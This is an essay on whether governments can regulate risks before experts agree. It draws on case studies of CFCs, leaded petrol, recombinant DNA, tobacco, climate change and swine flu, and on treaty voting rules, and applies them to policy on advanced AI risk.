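Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn, are not toxic and cost little to make. After they were invented in the 1930s, companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Nobody considered what they might do to the ozone layer, a thin scattering of ozone molecules high in the atmosphere that absorbs cancer-causing ultraviolet radiation. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone proposed that chlorine at that height would start a chain reaction that destroyed ozone for decades, although there seemed to be very little chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. The gases survive the lower atmosphere and drift slowly upward until radiation breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. Benedick (2005), who led the US team in the treaty negotiations, recalls in *The Case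 of the Montreal Protocol* that these ideas set off a "firestorm" among scientists and companies.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. In June 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement promising to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. Grundmann recounts that the company spent the following years arguing that no such evidence existed. Rowland toured the country calling for controls. Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could just as easily be double their estimate as half of it.

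US authorities disagreed about how long to wait before regulating CFCs. According to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, and a month later the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected a request for action because it thought the evidence was insufficient. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the Molina-Rowland hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, but two federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month. The CPSC changed its position that November, while most European countries and Japan remained cautious, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*.

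In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, with exemptions for products such as some inhaled medicines. Scientists at the time agreed only that CFCs were a "potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger", according to a historian quoted in *The scientific consensus* (Christie, 2009).

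The ban was a low-regret measure because companies could already sell pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used other gases. The CPSC estimated that the rule would affect at most half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the US each year, and most of the rest already used different propellants. Emissions from sprays had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the ban began, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Even so, EPA (1993) credits the ban with cutting the use of CFCs in sprays by about 95 percent, which eliminated nearly half of all US CFC consumption. Congress put off regulating refrigeration and other uses that lacked ready substitutes. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, considers this sequence one reason the policy survived changes in the science.

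### Forecasts that rose and fell

Those changes were large. In 1976 an Academy panel forecast that continued CFC use would eventually remove 7.5 percent of the world's ozone, and in 1979 it raised the figure to 16.5 percent. According to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), a British government report called such estimates doubtful. The Academy then lowered its forecast to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Anyone who insisted on a stable estimate before acting would have waited until at least 1984.

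Modellers had to simplify about 200 chemical reactions and guess how fast CFC use would grow. In one set of projections cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), assuming growth of 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent nearly doubled the predicted harm to health. Measurements did not resolve the uncertainty either. A 1981 industry paper in the archive of UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, lists three statistical analyses of ozone readings from 1970 to 1979. All three gave a slight increase in ozone as the best estimate, but in each case the true change could have been zero.

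Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessments, described the effects of the lower forecasts in a 1995 conversation published as *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015). Companies stopped research on substitutes because the predicted losses were small and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Watson thought this might have delayed substitutes by a decade. CFC emissions had also levelled off because of a recession, which made the problem look smaller, but they climbed again when the recession ended.

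In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to cooperate on research. They urged one another to control CFC emissions but set no binding cuts.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. No model had predicted it, and computers processing satellite data had rejected similar readings as errors. Researchers proposed several incompatible explanations for this "ozone hole", some of which did not involve human activity.

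### What negotiators knew in Montreal

Formal talks on binding controls opened in December 1986. The European Community, whose members included several large CFC producers, led the opposition. Benedick says that his team came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. Some US officials also tried to weaken the American position, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan eventually sided with Benedick.

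Benedick describes the evidence at this point as thin. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. The few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease, although the theory implied an increase. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly.

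This account leaves out a disputed claim that some researchers made in 1985, based on satellite data, that ozone was declining worldwide by about 1 percent a year. Ground stations suggested a smaller decline. The satellite figure turned out to be far too high because the researchers had made wrong assumptions about how part of the instruments degraded. So negotiators had some reports of global depletion but could not rely on them.

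In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production of halons, related compounds containing bromine, in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

Better evidence came about two weeks after the signing, when scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists who had reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements, announced its findings. In the panel's report, Watson, Albritton and colleagues put the loss between 1969 and 1986 at 1.7 to 3.0 percent across a band of the Northern Hemisphere that includes most of Europe and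 the United States. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent, more than the models had predicted. Much of this loss had therefore occurred before the negotiators met, but nobody had reliably distinguished it from the effects of the sunspot cycle and other natural variation.

### What the experts had agreed on

Benedick stresses how little anyone knew, but he also calls international scientific consensus "essential". He means an accepted common body of data and analysis, which he considers the prerequisite for a deal between governments that had seemed irreconcilable. Haas credits an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers, who gathered information, persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels governments used to make decisions. He thinks their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation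 facing everyone else.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, rejects the idea that governments acted because scientists agreed. He points out that the Trends Panel reported after the Montreal Protocol, and that even then its members agreed that ozone was declining but not on why. His earlier article, *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006), contrasts the ambitious ozone rules with more modest climate agreements based on a larger scientific consensus. It attributes the success on ozone to pressure from leading countries and a climate of expectation.

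The two sides differ partly because they are describing agreement on different questions. Watson told Grundmann that every model showed chlorine and bromine reducing ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Researchers had also established that CFCs last a long time and had detected in the stratosphere the form of chlorine that the theory required. They largely agreed that a hazard existed, but still disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose and where, whether a global loss had begun, and what had caused the Antarctic hole. Benedick is therefore right that governments had a shared assessment of the evidence, though they did not have proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, as Grundmann points out.

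Benedick and Grundmann both simplify the 1988 report. Benedick says that it implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". The panel wrote that the northern ozone losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to gases such as CFCs, which supports Grundmann. But it also found that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the loss over Antarctica, so it settled more about causes than Grundmann allows.

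They still disagree about whether governments needed the shared assessment. The United States banned spray cans in 1978 without one, although its own Academy had advised delay. An international treaty may need one. Watson recalled that around 1980 there were six or seven competing assessments, and that industry and others focused on the differences between them. He persuaded the sponsors to support a single assessment, and by 1985 about 150 scientists from many countries were working on it. The sponsoring agencies could suggest authors but could not choose or censor them. Where scientists disagreed, Watson wanted the document to present each view.

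Watson believed that policymakers would have argued forever without such an assessment. This is plausible because a government that distrusts American scientists may accept a report its own scientists helped write. But he was judging his own project, and nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without it. The assessment was certainly not enough to end the argument, because the European Community kept resisting strong controls after it appeared.

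In Haas's explanation, a well-placed group can influence policy even if other specialists remain unconvinced. However, a list of the group's members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. Because the group included the officials who negotiated the treaty, it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from its members' knowledge and how much from their government positions.

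### Other explanations for the treaty

The treaty may have depended more on the structure of the CFC industry than on scientific agreement. Five chemical companies in four countries dominated world production, and developing countries made very little, so a few governments could control most of the supply. The treaty would have been much harder to adopt if thousands of companies in a hundred countries had made CFCs.

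Companies also had alternatives. Pielke reports that DuPont identified the leading substitute for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but continued to oppose controls until 1986. Watson added that the long toxicity tests had not been done, and Benedick says that the 1987 targets were initially beyond the best available technology. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, describes a chicken-and-egg situation in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes.

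US producers had another reason to want a treaty: international controls would also bind their European competitors, who they said had gained an unfair advantage from the spray-can ban. In September 1986 an American alliance of about 500 producers and users of CFCs announced that it accepted such controls. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and a treaty promised better markets for new chemicals. They also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of new domestic rules. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise describes chemical companies that first opposed the treaty, then supported it and raced to capture the market for substitutes.

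This explanation gives scientific consensus a smaller role in 1987, but it does not show that regulation has to wait for industry. Industry's interest in a treaty came partly from the 1978 ban, which the government had imposed over industry's objections on the basis of a hypothesis.

The shock of the ozone hole is the hardest influence to assess. Watson said it was irrelevant to the official US position. He said he had advised the government to argue as if the hole did not exist, because he feared the treaty would lose its justification if the hole turned out to be natural. But he thought it mattered a great deal to the Europeans, and Grundmann believes it convinced DuPont. It did not make ozone a leading public concern in the United States. Americans polled a few months after the signing ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

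The ozone hole makes the Montreal Protocol a weaker example of acting on theory than Benedick suggests. Governments had already seen a dramatic loss of ozone in one place, even if they did not know the cause. The spray-can ban is a better example, because Congress and the agencies acted before anyone had observed any loss. The ban was also much cheaper, and one country could adopt it alone.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

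The negotiators expected the science to change, so they included regular reviews in the treaty. UNEP's *Article 6* required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they had to convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. Governments that thought the 1987 cuts were too weak could sign in the hope of strengthening them later, and those that doubted the science knew that the parties would consider new evidence.

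The evidence supported stronger controls. Scientists concluded that merely stabilising atmospheric chlorine and bromine would make the Antarctic ozone loss permanent. By March 1989 the twelve members of the European Community had agreed to ban the chemicals, according to press reports that Haas cites. In London in June 1990, the parties tightened the schedule on the basis of the Article 6 assessments, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's text of *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Governments eventually expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90, and industrial countries phased out the most damaging ones. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal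 Protocol*.

The treaty that governments signed in 1987, while the science was disputed, reduced the risk to the ozone layer but was not a complete solution. Someone who thinks that effective policy needs consensus can object, largely correctly, that the later phase-outs saved the ozone layer and that governments agreed to them after the evidence had become much stronger. But the first treaty made those later steps easier. Once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they had a reason to invest in alternatives. Several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes four months after the signing. If governments had waited for the Trends Panel before starting to negotiate, they would have begun in 1988 with no treaty to amend and an industry that had done less to prepare.

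Scheduled reviews work best when a danger grows slowly and gives warning. Even CFCs did not fully fit this pattern. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica tripled with no visible effect on ozone before it passed a threshold and the springtime collapse began. A review held just before that point would have found no sign of damage.

### One favourable case

The ozone case shows that governments can adopt a useful control, nationally or by treaty, before specialists agree that the harm is happening and what is causing it. It does not show that governments can do so before specialists agree that there is a credible way for the harm to occur, because by 1987 they had agreed on a credible way for CFCs to damage the ozone layer. People who doubt that advanced AI could cause human extinction often dispute that there is a credible way for it to do so, so for them the ozone treaty is not a precedent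 for acting on that risk.

One success also does not show how often such efforts succeed. Scholars study the Montreal Protocol so closely because it worked, and it benefited from few producers, feasible substitutes and a quantity that instruments could measure. A handful of companies also lead the development of the most capable AI systems, but it is much less clear what the equivalent of the substitute chemicals would be, or what governments could measure to find out that a first agreement on AI was too weak.

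## Other risks: action before agreement, and agreement without action

### Lead in petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it raised the octane rating and let engines run more efficiently. Some scientists worried from the beginning that the exhaust would poison people. Fifty years later scientists still could not prove it, but in November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives, including Ethyl Corporation and DuPont, challenged the order in court.

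The two sides agreed that lead is toxic in large amounts, that people can absorb it from the air, and that cars emitted about 90 percent of the lead in the air. They disagreed about how much of that lead reached people's blood. This was hard to measure because an adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day from food, some city children also ate flaking lead paint, and nobody could tell where lead came from once it was in the blood. Researchers could not find a comparison group that breathed clean air, and could not ethically give volunteers large doses. EPA at first tried to relate blood lead directly to the concentration in the air, but dropped this approach after heavy criticism. It then argued that lead from exhaust added to a total that was already too high in many city children, relying partly on studies of traffic police and garage mechanics, who breathed far more exhaust than most people.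 EPA and the judges on both sides recognised that the studies were inconclusive, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976).

A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington first set the rule aside, with one dissent, but in March 1976 the full court upheld it by five votes to four. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976) interprets a clause of the Clean Air Act that let EPA control an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies said that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes without damage. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule as well as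 a greater risk of a lesser harm. Like the action threshold, the probability needed to justify regulation therefore falls as the harm gets worse, although Wright left out the cost and effectiveness of the measure.

Wright drew on a 1975 case in which another appeals court told a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. That court called the medical theory that the waste caused cancer "acceptable but unproved". Because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop. Wright thought that an agency that always waited for certainty could only react to harm, not prevent it. He allowed EPA to draw conclusions from trends, theory and preliminary data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

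Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, held that the only convincing proof of potential harm is harm that has already happened. Under that standard, EPA could never have prevented a new kind of harm. His objection to the evidence was stronger, because EPA had rejected some studies for failing to control for other sources of lead but relied on others with the same flaw. The majority answered that the many conflicting variables in real life tend to hide effects, so a study that finds an effect deserves more weight than one that does not. That is only partly right, because a confounding factor can also create a false effect; for example, city residents who breathed more exhaust may also have lived with more old lead paint.

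Before the case began, Congress had largely settled how much proof EPA needed. The House version of the 1970 law would have required "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence. The final version required EPA only to consider that evidence, so legislators had deliberately lowered the burden of proof while the science was still unsettled.

Later evidence vindicated the rule. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because refiners removed lead from petrol. Researchers also found that lead harmed children's intelligence at levels below the 10 to 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood that the court said everyone had, which suggests that EPA's rule was, if anything, too weak.

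But the health evidence did not have to justify the change alone. Car makers were fitting catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. A separate EPA rule already required the sale of unleaded petrol, and most new cars from 1975 needed it, so lead would have declined anyway as old cars wore out. Oil companies came to favour a replacement for lead called MTBE, which reduced smog but had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks by the end of the 1990s and polluted groundwater. *MTBE* (McGarity 2019) treats this as a regulatory failure that EPA or Congress had several chances to prevent. The Clean Air Act required EPA to consider the likely substitutes before it prohibited an additive, but Wright's opinion noted that this duty did not on its face apply to a rule that only limited one.

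### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined (or "recombinant") DNA into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned him that this could be extremely dangerous, and Berg stopped. Within a year new methods had made such experiments much easier.

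In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the second as doing the same with DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had observed any harm. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that many scientists objected to the request but that all of them complied.

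About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that their assessments of the risks "may differ", but that few, if any, thought the methods entirely safe. They agreed to match the safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment. For the safest work, scientists only had to wear lab coats and keep food out of the laboratory. The riskiest work they allowed required airlocks, showers on leaving and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. They ruled out some experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The statement recommends that safeguards be strictest at the start and change as people learn more.

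*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that three eminent biologists, James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' document. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it and campaigned for years against laws to control the research, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Other critics wanted more caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a public hearing in 1976 at which some objected that experiments were multiplying before anyone understood the risks, that private companies would not have to follow the rules, or that the public had too little say.

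That July, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines that mostly followed the scientists' recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines were not law, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

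The scientists at Asilomar had reached something close to an incompletely theorised agreement. Some thought the danger serious, and others mainly wanted to get back to work or to keep politicians from writing the rules. On the last night, a law professor's talk about who would be liable if somebody got hurt frightened the audience and helped produce the next day's recommendations. The scientists were also less united than they appeared. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside them. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspects that the organisers feared outsiders would take control if the scientists looked divided.

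The feared organisms never appeared. Berg writes that scientists have done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, and by the mid-1990s most of the experiments were unregulated. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, but she does not think this alone makes the caution unreasonable, because its advocates did not necessarily think a disaster was likely. The caution delayed some experiments by about seven months and required a good deal of containment equipment. It also led biochemists who were new to handling microbes to learn safer habits.

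It is harder to know whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance of an escape. The procedures would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroyed civilisation. The same would apply to any AI measure that only made an irreversible disaster less likely in any given period.

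### Tobacco after 1964

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee had reviewed thousands of studies. Tobacco companies had been able to object to proposed members, so they could not easily dismiss the committee as biased against them. Few qualified specialists without ties to the industry disputed the finding.

Congress responded in 1965 with a law requiring a mild warning on cigarette packets. It also stopped states and federal agencies from requiring stronger warnings. This protected the companies from the Federal Trade Commission, which had wanted warnings in advertisements too. Cigarette advertisements stopped running on television and radio in 1971, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 33 percent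 in 1980 and 12 percent in 2022. The consensus probably contributed to the decline, but the decline took decades, and smoking killed millions of people in the meantime.

The companies had been preparing for bad news since 1953. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to support research. The committee they set up paid scientists to study other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity, and publicised doubts about the effects of smoking. An executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public.

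If people believe that government should act only when experts agree, anyone who profits from delay has a reason to pay for dissent. A company can block action by keeping a few experts in disagreement, which is much cheaper than winning the argument. Tobacco companies, for example, did not have to persuade anyone that cigarettes were safe.

The tobacco case is a poor guide to whether a particular disagreement is genuine. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use it to argue for public disclosure and independent testing, because tobacco companies suppressed research that consumers and legislators needed. But they say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction work at universities and gain nothing from doubting it. Tobacco scientists were also disputing extensive evidence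 about people who had already died, and no such evidence exists for extinction from AI.

### Climate change

Scientists have studied carbon dioxide and climate since the nineteenth century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses the research, said in 1990 that it might take a decade or more to clearly detect human influence on the climate. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" influence. By 2013 it called humans "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called their influence "unequivocal".

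Governments also reached several agreements on climate change. In 1992 they adopted a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrial countries a target of cutting emissions by an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008 to 2012. After failing to agree on new terms in Copenhagen in 2009, governments accepted a common temperature goal in Paris in 2015, but each country chose its own contribution. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

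One reply is that the experts had not agreed on what mattered. Grundmann calls the climate consensus minimal because scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but not on how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and the costs and benefits of cutting emissions depend on that amount. This was a reasonable point in 2018, but in 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C. Even the bottom of that range implies serious harm, yet emissions continued to rise.

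Grundmann's other explanation is stronger. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but in the 1990s nobody could cheaply replace coal, oil and gas, which transport, farming, housing and industry depend on. He calls climate change a "wicked" problem, meaning that people disagree even about what would count as a solution. Some governments adopted what he calls no-regret policies, such as fuel-efficiency rules, which made sense after the 1970s oil crisis regardless of what happened to the climate. These policies helped but were far too weak to meet the temperature goals.

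Climate policy has had some success. UNEP estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from projections of 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Much of the improvement came from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which governments had subsidised when they were expensive. Agreement among scientists gave governments a reason for those subsidies, but falling prices probably did more to spread the technology than any further agreement could have.

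### The swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected as many as 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It appeared related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford invited leading scientists to the White House, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. He asked for a show of hands on whether to vaccinate the whole country, and everyone raised a hand. Congress provided $135 million for the program.

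Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. Nobody had asked the scientists for these estimates, and they had agreed on a measure even though the estimates differed by up to a factor of ten.

The virus had caused no further outbreak by the time vaccination began in October, and no pandemic followed. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, when reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

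The original decision was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, about the contemporary estimate for the 1957 pandemic, and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, the programme would have saved 700 lives on average, at a federal cost of about $190,000 each. The worse mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. The government could have made an if-then commitment by storing the vaccine and waiting to see whether the virus spread, as one of its advisers suggested in March and Sabin recommended a few months later. Defenders of immediate vaccination replied that influenza might spread faster than nurses could inject people. That worry was reasonable in March, but less so in October, after eight months without another outbreak.

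| Case | Expert opinion at the time | Measure | What drove it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1973 | Agreed that lead is toxic; divided on the harm from exhaust | Gradual cut in lead content | Precautionary law; catalytic converters | Large health gains; one substitute polluted groundwater |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Agreed that some risk was possible; divided on its size | Moratorium, then containment rules | Worried scientists; fear of outside regulation; NIH funding | Danger barely existed; NIH relaxed the rules |
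| Tobacco, from 1964 | Near-agreement that smoking causes lung cancer | Weak warnings; stronger rules much later | Health evidence, against industry lobbying and manufactured doubt | Smoking fell slowly; millions died |
| Climate change, from 1992 | Growing agreement on the human cause; less on the amount of warming | Emission targets, then voluntary pledges | Scientific assessments, against dependence on fossil fuels | Emissions rose; projected warming fell somewhat |
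| Swine flu, 1976 | Agreed on vaccination; chance of a pandemic put at 2 to 20 percent | Mass vaccination | Fort Dix outbreak; memory of 1918 | No pandemic; the vaccine harmed some people |

### What a handful of chosen cases can prove

Leaded petrol is a good counterexample to the claim that policy needs expert consensus, whatever the reason for choosing it, because regulation worked even though specialists disputed the main question. But they agreed that lead is poisonous, so the case, like the ozone treaty, does not cover hazards whose existence is disputed. Recombinant DNA comes closer, but it cannot show that early rules reduce risk, because there was hardly any risk to reduce. Tobacco and climate change refute the claim that consensus is sufficient, unless "sufficient" means only that governments do something eventually.

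Such cases are much less useful for estimating how often early action is wise. Suppose governments took 100 measures before experts agreed, of which 20 prevented real harm and 80 were needless. If historians later write about nine tenths of the successes and one tenth of the needless measures, readers will hear of 18 successes and 8 needless measures, and conclude that early action works about 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. Acting early could still have been right in all 100 cases, if missing a real danger is more than four times as bad as taking a needless precaution, but nobody could learn that from the famous cases.

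Researchers who collect precedents for AI know about this problem. Grace notes that the actions around Asilomar mostly achieved their immediate goals, but that this is to be expected of actions picked out afterwards as important. AI Impacts, a research group, lists early efforts against distant risks, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. It chose cases for their resemblance to work on AI risk and left assessing their success for later. This stops the outcome from influencing the choice, but the efforts people remember are still not a random sample.

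Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made the best attempt to count needless measures, in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a risk that was not real, and judged only four to be false alarms, including swine flu. This is some evidence that needless precautions are rarer than critics claim. However, they set aside many cases as unresolved or as trade-offs between risks, and their list would have missed any needless rule that nobody complained about. Historians also have little reason to write about warnings that governments rightly ignored.

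The date of a consensus is another choice that people make in hindsight. Doctors had strong evidence about smoking by the mid-1950s, and some historians think that the experts had effectively agreed by then. If so, the United States waited about a decade to put a warning on cigarette packets, but the delay is only two years if the consensus is dated to 1964. The choice matters less for climate change, because emissions rose after each of the dates when scientists could be said to have agreed (1995, 2007 or 2021). It is safest to read what specialists wrote at the time, as the judges did in *Ethyl*, before looking at who turned out to be right.

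### Conditions for early action, and whether AI meets them

Cheap substitutes helped in both of the early cases, because refiners could raise octane in other ways and biologists could use weakened bacteria. The lack of cheap substitutes for fossil fuels did much to delay action on climate change. For AI, whether a substitute is needed depends on the policy. A company can test a model or protect its weights and still sell it, but if a government bans general systems more capable than people, there is no obvious substitute. Narrower systems might provide some of the benefits, such as new medicines, but nobody knows how many.

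It also helps if only a few people or companies have to comply. Molecular biology was a small field in 1974, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that scientists would find it harder to reach a voluntary agreement today, partly because of commercial pressure. The few companies that lead AI development compete fiercely, and other developers tend to catch up with their capabilities, so a rule aimed at a few companies may work only temporarily.

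The Asilomar rules and the lead limits could both be adjusted. Governments can likewise relax a reporting duty or a testing rule if AI turns out to be safer than they feared. The swine flu programme lacked this advantage because vaccinations cannot be undone.

Shocks mattered less in these cases than one might expect. No disaster preceded the lead rule or the 1974 moratorium, although the film *The Andromeda Strain* had shown people what an escaped organism might do. The only real shock, at Fort Dix, led to the needless measure. Campaigners who want governments to act before "another warning shot" evidently think AI has already produced some. A sceptic can accept that those incidents happened and still regard them as ordinary software failures, so further incidents may lead to new rules without agreement about the risk of extinction.

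Self-governance by a technical field is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that somewhat resemble AI. It identified several conditions that favour self-governance, including support from credentialed scientists and a credible threat of government action. AI meets the first condition much better now than in 2015, when Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk, because Hinton and Bengio are among those calling for action. The second is harder to judge, because the threat of legislation from a divided Congress may not seem very credible.

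In both early cases, an institution already had the power to act. Congress had given EPA authority over fuel additives before anyone proved that exhaust was harmful, and NIH could stop funding laboratories that ignored its guidelines. Private investors finance most frontier AI, so no public funder has comparable influence over the companies. In 2004, Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes shaped by economic self-interest and conflicts over deeply held values, and the dispute over AI involves both. He thought compromise in such cases might have to come from politics, where a majority can decide.

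## Treaties: whether every country has to agree

A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, so a majority of countries cannot outvote the rest as a majority of legislators usually can within a country. Many international conferences also use a consensus rule, which lets any single member block a decision. States negotiating over AI therefore first have to settle how many of them must agree to a decision.

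### The cost of unanimity

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in a chapter available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Any rule has two drawbacks for this person. The first is the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes, which is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group, falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the time and effort needed to reach a decision, which rises with the number who must agree. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

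Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the number of votes required approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 of 100 votes and one member demands too much, its supporters can turn to somebody else. If it needs all 100, no member can be replaced, so each can try to take the whole benefit of the deal. Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn members to gain the most, and thought that large groups would hardly ever agree.

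These hypothetical figures, in arbitrary units, show how the best rule depends on what is at stake.

| Members who must agree | Cost of unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total | Total if unwanted decisions cost 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Half | 30 | 10 | 40 | 1,510 |
| Two thirds | 18 | 15 | 33 | 915 |
| Nine tenths | 5 | 40 | 45 | 290 |
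| All | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

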